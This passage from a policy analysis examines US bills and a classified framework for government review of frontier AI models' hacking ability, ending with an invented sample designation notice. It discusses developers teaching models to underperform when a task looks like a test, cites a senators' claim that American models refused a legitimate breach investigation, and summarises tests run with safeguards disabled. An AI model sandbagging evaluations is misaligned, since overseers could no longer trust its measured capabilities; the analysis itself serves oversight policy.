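Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately. For the first year and a half, the government could therefore have its strongest power without the published standards meant to guide it.

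### Reasons, secrets and appeals under the bills

Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act would govern much of what the new Commerce regulator had to tell a company. An agency that refuses a written application must normally give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". This requirement would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because every release would begin with an application. Before suspending a licence, an agency must usually describe the problem in writing and give the holder a chance to fix it, but it can skip both steps when public safety requires it.

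A company could also ask a court to set aside a final order as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, including an order to halt a model under the FRONTIER or SAFE proposals. Anthropic could not do this in June because export law excludes that kind of review. Any of the bills would lose this advantage if its sponsors copied the exclusion into it. Setting a deadline for officials to give reasons after an emergency order would be a narrower way to let them act quickly.

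The executive order on classification would still govern secret evidence under all three proposals unless Congress changed the rules. A court could read such evidence privately, even in a licensing case. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the loss of two foreign pilots' certificates after reviewing classified evidence the pilots could not see. Someone with a right to a written explanation might therefore not get a useful one.

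The choice of evaluator would affect how much of the evidence was secret from the start. A private verifier working for a developer would often hold the developer's confidential material, which the government generally could not classify and the developer could publish. Under the July FRONTIER text, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report would have to explain the verifier's methods, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it found and the fixes it recommended. The developer could then correct a factual mistake before the government acted on it.

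Government evaluators could use classified knowledge of real attacks, which private verifiers may lack. But a secret test is hard to run on a developer's own computers, because they could record the questions. The evaluators would need to use isolated equipment or let some of the developer's staff see the test.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is an annotated blueprint for a federal release check that would require a new industry of private verifiers. According to its notes, government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers, and the check would work only as well as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. CAISI's small budget makes that a serious problem for any plan that relies on it, including the SAFE draft.

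The White House is acting before Congress has settled this. Hashim and colleagues report that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI supported licensing early on. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Schiff's bill proposes something similar. Hashim and colleagues note that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have more recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Calling for standards commits OpenAI to less than calling for licensing, because it leaves open who could stop a release.

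Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal bill to legislators, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

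Anthropic lost the use of two models for much of June, so it has a commercial interest in limiting the government's power. But its experience also supports a better argument for limits, which is that officials have broad powers and few duties to explain how they use them. Those powers are broad partly because Congress wrote them for other purposes. A bill could restrict them and still let officials stop a dangerous model under a clearer standard.

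Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June export controls had given Anthropic no due process and that legislation should correct this. He thought the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety. But he also thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too many state laws.

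## What an unclassified explanation would need to contain

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the public can learn only what officials choose to publish or what a court makes them release. On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly told the administration what they wanted to know. They wrote to the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, the President's chief of staff, and the heads of ONCD and the White House science office, but not to the NSA's Director, who decides which models are covered.

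### The senators' nine questions

In the letter, which Senator Schiff's office published, the senators asked for:

1. the public process and standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict;
2. the legal authority for restrictions, including whether export controls will apply to foreigners inside the United States;
3. the agencies and officials who evaluate the risk and make the decisions;
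4. whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and under what authority;
5. how a company can contest a decision, including notice, technical evidence, deadlines, emergencies and appeal;
6. the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction, including how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or an unacceptable capability;
7. the authority for asking a company to change a model, and how officials record such requests;
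8. how the government will avoid cutting off American customers, allies, operators of critical infrastructure and foreign employees who pose no threat;
9. whether the actions against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could push users towards Chinese ones.

The letter requested an unclassified response within 30 days of receipt, "with a classified annex if necessary". It gave no separate reason for that format, but the rest of the letter explains it. The main worry was that developers, cloud providers, customers and allies would plan around the risk of suddenly losing a model, and most of them could not read a classified answer. The letter also called for Congress to write a law on model reviews, which Congress would have to debate in public. It argued that officials who use powers delegated by Congress, such as export control, must keep Congress fully informed.

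The letter is more moderate than the press release from Senator Gillibrand's office, which called current policy "a disaster". The senators accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers in June. Their evidence about China is weak. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic, but share prices rise for many reasons. They also noted that after OpenAI's models broke into a company's network in July, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. The senators suggested that American developers are being overcautious because they fear the government, but gave no evidence that this caused the refusals.

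No reply seems to have become public by early December. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* noted that none of the addressees immediately responded to a request for comment. The 30 days ran out in early September, and around September 10 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials may have answered the senators privately, but the senators published their own letter and would have had little reason to hide an unclassified reply.

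A good answer to the letter would state general policy. When officials designate a company's model, the company also needs to know why they chose that model. A full explanation therefore includes both standing rules, which the government publishes once, and a short notice for each decision.

### De Mooy's five questions

Two days after the letter, Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a simpler test in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, wrote that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the framework:

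- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
- What will the public be told, and when?

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some details of the benchmark should stay secret. She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the length of encryption key, or the computer performance, at which a product needed a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because a company knows its product's key length but has to measure a model's hacking ability. De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. The secret tests would then decide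 the result. She warns that computing power alone is a poor guide, because cheap extra training can change what a model can do.

De Mooy proposes releasing a model by default when its review runs out of time, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their basis. Release is already the legal default under Executive Order 14409, which gives the government no power to hold a model back. But in July OpenAI waited for a "green light" it did not legally need, and a written default would make it easier for the next company to release its model once the time runs out.

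She would also limit reviews to five results: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons for each result. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, and prompt notice of any restriction. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the programme unless it was reauthorised. In her view, officials may keep particular technical findings secret, but not whether a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended.

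### What testers already publish

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been publishing hacking results for the most capable American models all year, which weakens an objection officials could raise, that even a short notice would reveal too much about a dangerous model. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. The model also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. AISI also named the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

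By December, AISI had built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The abstract of the accompanying paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show how the models perform with them on. AISI also disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

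AISI built its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The test results are nevertheless public. Publishing them also had a practical use. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results came out, the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

In the United States, CAISI published its July results for Kimi K3 beside those of other models, with error bars showing each score's uncertainty. Private testers also publish results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including a memory error in a widely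 used database system. Irregular described these flaws only in general terms, explaining that some might still be present in systems that people use.

Together, these reports show that testers can publish a model's name, scores, test conditions and rank among rivals. None of them gives a threshold at which a government will act, or shows that the NSA could safely publish its own tests. The evidence is also limited because AISI cannot designate a model, so developers have less reason to train their models to do badly on its tests.

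### The contents, item by item

#### What the government decided

A notice should begin by naming the model and its version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra separately. Developers release updates often, so a notice without a version number would soon be ambiguous. The notice should also say whether the decision covers later versions, and whether officials tested the model alone or as part of a larger system. De Mooy argues that danger increasingly comes from groups of models that share tools and data, a danger that a test of one model can miss.

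Officials need to explain the legal effect just as clearly, including what the company must do, what it may refuse and what happens to its existing customers. Lutnick's June letter left even a former Commerce adviser unsure whether it restricted the public chatbot. If officials are only making a request, they should say so in writing.

Officials should also name the statute or order they rely on. Laws are public, so naming one reveals no secret, and it lets the company check whether officials have met the law's conditions. In June, outside lawyers could not check this until Bloomberg published the letter. If the immediate authority is a classified presidential directive, officials can still name the public law behind it.

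#### The evidence

The category of capability is the kind of harm that worries officials, such as hacking or help with a biological weapon. Executive Order 14409 already limits the NSA's benchmark to hacking, but hacking ranges from finding a simple flaw to taking over a well-defended network. OpenAI has shown how to be more precise without publishing a test. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that use them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

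The standard of proof, meaning how sure officials must be, can decide the result. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not "rule out" that the model was Critical. That standard is much easier to meet than showing that the model is probably Critical. The executive order doesn't specify which standard the NSA's Director should use.

Suppose the government designates any model that can complete a simulated attack at least half the time. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An official would not designate the model if the standard were that it probably meets the threshold, but would if the standard were only that this can't be ruled out. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence. The same method gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/12), or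 about 73%, so that model would qualify under either standard.

Officials should describe the kind of tests they ran, how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on. A test with safeguards off indicates what a thief who stole the weights could do, while a test with them on indicates what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the government restricted Astra because of tests like AISI's, it would need to explain how much weight it gave to those refusals. Officials should also describe smaller details of the test setup that affect what a result means. For example, when Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks, so the model had not completely taken over the browser.

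The notice should compare the model with models people can already use. Restricting a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally good one, and it is unfair to the developer if a rival's equivalent stays on sale. Anthropic made both complaints in June, and the senators asked for consistent treatment of developers with comparable models. Such comparisons are feasible. AISI, for example, found that open-weight models, which were six to ten months behind the best closed models in 2025, had narrowed the gap. It warned that this did not predict whether they would match the newest jumps in ability. A comparison can also support a restriction, because delaying a model that is far ahead of its rivals gives defenders more time.

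#### Who decided, and who checked

The NSA's Director is responsible for covered models, but it can be hard to tell who is responsible for other restrictions. Lutnick signed the June letter, Sacks explained it to the public, and Kessler later told Congress that such evaluations were CAISI's job. The senators asked the administration to explain the roles of seven bodies. A notice should give the deciding official's title and the agencies that official consulted, so that the company knows whom to write to and Congress knows whom to question. It doesn't need to name the people who ran the tests.

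The explanation should also record any outside check, such as a second laboratory repeating some of the tests, as under the proposal for outside assessors, or a comparison with published results from AISI. "None" would be an acceptable entry, because readers would then know that the finding rested on one agency's work and could be more cautious about it.

#### What happens next

A company needs to know what would fix the problem. Export law already requires the Bureau of Industry and Security, before it refuses an ordinary licence application, to tell the applicant what changes, if any, would allow the Bureau to reconsider. The Bureau must also give the legal basis, the specific considerations as far as security allows, and how to appeal. Anthropic got no such notice in June because it had not applied for a licence. De Mooy is right that export control includes the basic rights she wants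 for AI developers, but those rights don't apply to every order.

The remedy should be something both sides can measure, unlike Anthropic's general commitments in June. Sometimes no remedy exists because the danger comes from the model's ability rather than its safeguards. Officials should then explain what else would end the restriction, such as equally capable models becoming widely available.

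Every notice needs a review date, because a model's relative danger changes within months. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest model in June, and by December it was failing a test that two of its successors passed every time. De Mooy's default to release could apply here too, with a restriction lapsing unless the responsible official renewed it. An overworked agency might let a necessary restriction expire by accident, but renewing one would take only a signature and a page of reasons, a small burden for a measure that may cost a company a large part of its revenue.

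The notice should then state how long the company has to reply, who will consider the reply and when that person must decide. The company should see the unclassified evidence before it replies, as the Ralls ruling normally requires when property is at stake. De Mooy would add an appeal to a different part of government. If no appeal exists, as seems to be the case for the covered label, the government should tell the company that too.

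The last item is a list of what officials are withholding and why, like the index that Bot Mutiny described in the FOIA case. A designated company should get this list with the decision, without having to sue. Each entry should have its own reason, because the company can waive its commercial confidentiality but cannot declassify anything.

Other matters, including the criteria for trusted partners, the maximum length of a review and the yearly statistics, belong in the standing rules. Some of the framework's terms would be harmless to publish. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development. The White House agreed. If that term were published, smaller developers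 would know they could keep testing, and foreign spies would gain nothing useful.

### The case for secrecy

Developers could tune their models to avoid designation, most easily if they knew the test tasks. A company that knew only the score that triggers designation could still aim just below it, or teach the model to do badly whenever a task looked like a test. Even careful notices would gradually reveal the threshold, because readers could compare designated models with undesignated ones.

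This is a good reason to hide the tasks, and probably the exact score, but not the legal effect, the deciding official or the general kind of ability. Schools publish the pass mark and keep the exam questions secret. AI testers may be able to do the same, since *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new NIST programme will grade models using exclusive data. A developer that can't see the tasks can honestly lower its score only by building a model that is worse at hacking, which officials would welcome. It could still teach the model to hide its ability, but testers have to look for that whether or not they publish anything. Tuning would be a bigger problem under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act than it is now, when a developer can decline to take part.

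Officials should withhold details of unpatched flaws. If a model found a flaw in a popular database during a government test, attackers could use a description of it before the maker had a fix. Even a vague hint might be enough, now that attackers can have their own models search a product. A notice can be vaguer than Irregular's account, giving the number of previously unknown flaws the model found but not the type of product. The danger mostly passes once users have installed the fix, so the withheld details need a much earlier release date than the ten-year default for classified information.

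The NSA also has to protect its own methods. Its test tasks may copy techniques it uses against foreign networks or depend on flaws it has kept secret. A detailed breakdown of scores could show an adversary which defences the agency finds difficult. The argument for putting this material in an annex is very strong. But the agency could run other tests that contain none of its secrets, as AISI did on Zero Energy, and base the public explanation on those. If only the secret tests supported a designation, officials could say so, and a judge or a congressional committee could look at the results. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process already combines public rules with secret details.

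Trade secrets raise a different problem because they belong to the company. A notice about an unreleased model would announce the product to competitors and might move the developer's share price. Developers could respond by keeping their models away from the government, which would defeat a voluntary programme. Officials should therefore send the company the notice at once and publish it when the model comes out, or earlier if the company agrees. They shouldn't cite a company's confidentiality as a reason for silence when the company wants the facts made public. Anthropic described the June bypass publicly within hours of the order, so the risk to its trade secrets can't explain why the Commerce Department declined to comment.

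Finally, officials may have to act before they can write a proper explanation. If attackers were already using a jailbreak, they could do more damage during a week spent drafting a notice. The senators allowed for this by asking for "standards for emergency action". But officials know some facts from the start, including the name of the model, the law they are using and the official in charge. Lutnick put all three in his June letter on the same day as the government's telephone call.

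Secrecy also makes the reviews less valuable to customers. Campus Technology points out that customers might treat a government test as a useful signal about a model, but they can't do so without knowing which tests officials ran, what counted as passing, or how one model compares with another.

### Who may see what the notice leaves out

Officials can share many secrets with the company or Congress while keeping them from the public. Who should see each one depends on who needs it to correct a mistake or supervise the agency.

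| Withheld matter | Who may see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's detailed scores and records of the test runs | The company's cleared staff, and Congress | The developer is the most likely to notice a mistake |
| How someone bypassed the safeguards | The company, and Congress on request | The company has to repair them |
| The exact threshold | Congress | The company could tune its next model to it |
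| Scores of rivals' unreleased models | Congress | They are other companies' trade secrets |
| Intelligence about who is trying to obtain the model | Congress, through its intelligence committees | It could expose sources |
| Test tasks still in use, and the names of intelligence sources | Neither, in ordinary cases | One leak could ruin the test or endanger a person |
| Details of unpatched flaws in other companies' software | Neither, but the software's maker should get them | Only the maker can fix them for everyone |

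Members of Congress can read classified material without a security clearance, although their staff need one. The law also entitles the intelligence committees to be kept informed about intelligence activities, so they could press for some of the material in the "neither" rows.

Companies are in a weaker position. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, but a small developer may employ nobody cleared to read a classified annex, so it could respond only to the public notice. The government could clear one of the developer's engineers or an outside lawyer, or write an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, as the Ninth Circuit expected the Treasury to do for the Oregon charity. A summary is quicker, which matters when the product may be out of date in six months.

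### A worked example

The example below is a notice designating an imaginary model, Larch 2.1, as a covered frontier model, shown alongside the contents of the notice's annex. The company, dates, findings and numbers are also invented.

| Item | Public notice (invented) | Classified annex (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Larch 2.1, made by Fennimore Labs. We tested it alone, with standard hacking tools. Later versions need a new finding. | A code identifying the exact weights |
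| Legal effect | Fennimore may offer the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners receive the model, or decline. This notice does not block its release. | Nothing |
| Authority | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 | Nothing |
| Capability | Taking over a well-defended company network without human help | The techniques the model used |
| Standard of proof | The model is more likely than not above the threshold. | The threshold and the calculation |
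| Tests | With safeguards off, the model succeeded in 31 of 40 runs. With safeguards on, it succeeded in 2 of 40. | The network designs, the tasks and full records of the runs |
| Comparison | With safeguards off, the best model already on sale succeeded in 12 of 40 runs, and the best downloadable model in 3. | Scores of rivals' unreleased models |
| Who decided | The NSA's Director, on 4 March 2027, after consulting ONCD, the President's science adviser, CISA's head and other Pentagon officials | The written advice of each office |
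| Outside check | A federally funded laboratory repeated ten runs with safeguards off, and the model succeeded in eight. | The laboratory's report |
| What would end the designation | Proof of an error in our tests, or the general release of equally capable models | Nothing |
| Review date | 4 June 2027. The designation lapses that day unless the Director renews it with reasons. | Nothing |
| Recourse | Fennimore may reply by 18 March. An official outside the NSA will answer by 17 April. | Instructions for Fennimore's cleared staff on reading the model's scores and run records |
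| What we are withholding | The tasks and the threshold, because developers could tune models to them; two software flaws, until their makers fix them; rivals' scores, which are commercially confidential | The withheld material, with a release date for each classified part |

Fennimore would receive this notice on 4 March, and the public would see it when the model was released. Even without the annex, Fennimore's engineers could check whether the testers had used the right version and the usual tools. Customers could see that the safeguards stopped most attacks and that the model would remain on sale.

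The executive order already supplies the authority, the deciding official and the legal effect, but the administration would have to add an expiry date, an outside check and an appeal to the framework. The scores are the most debatable entry. If the NSA could measure this ability only with tasks drawn from its own operations, it might move the numbers to the annex and write "well above the threshold" in their place. The second laboratory's opinion would then matter much more, because the public would have no figures to judge by.

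In an emergency, officials could send a partial explanation on the first day, stating the model's name, the decision's legal effect, the authority for it, who made it, and the date by which they would send the rest.
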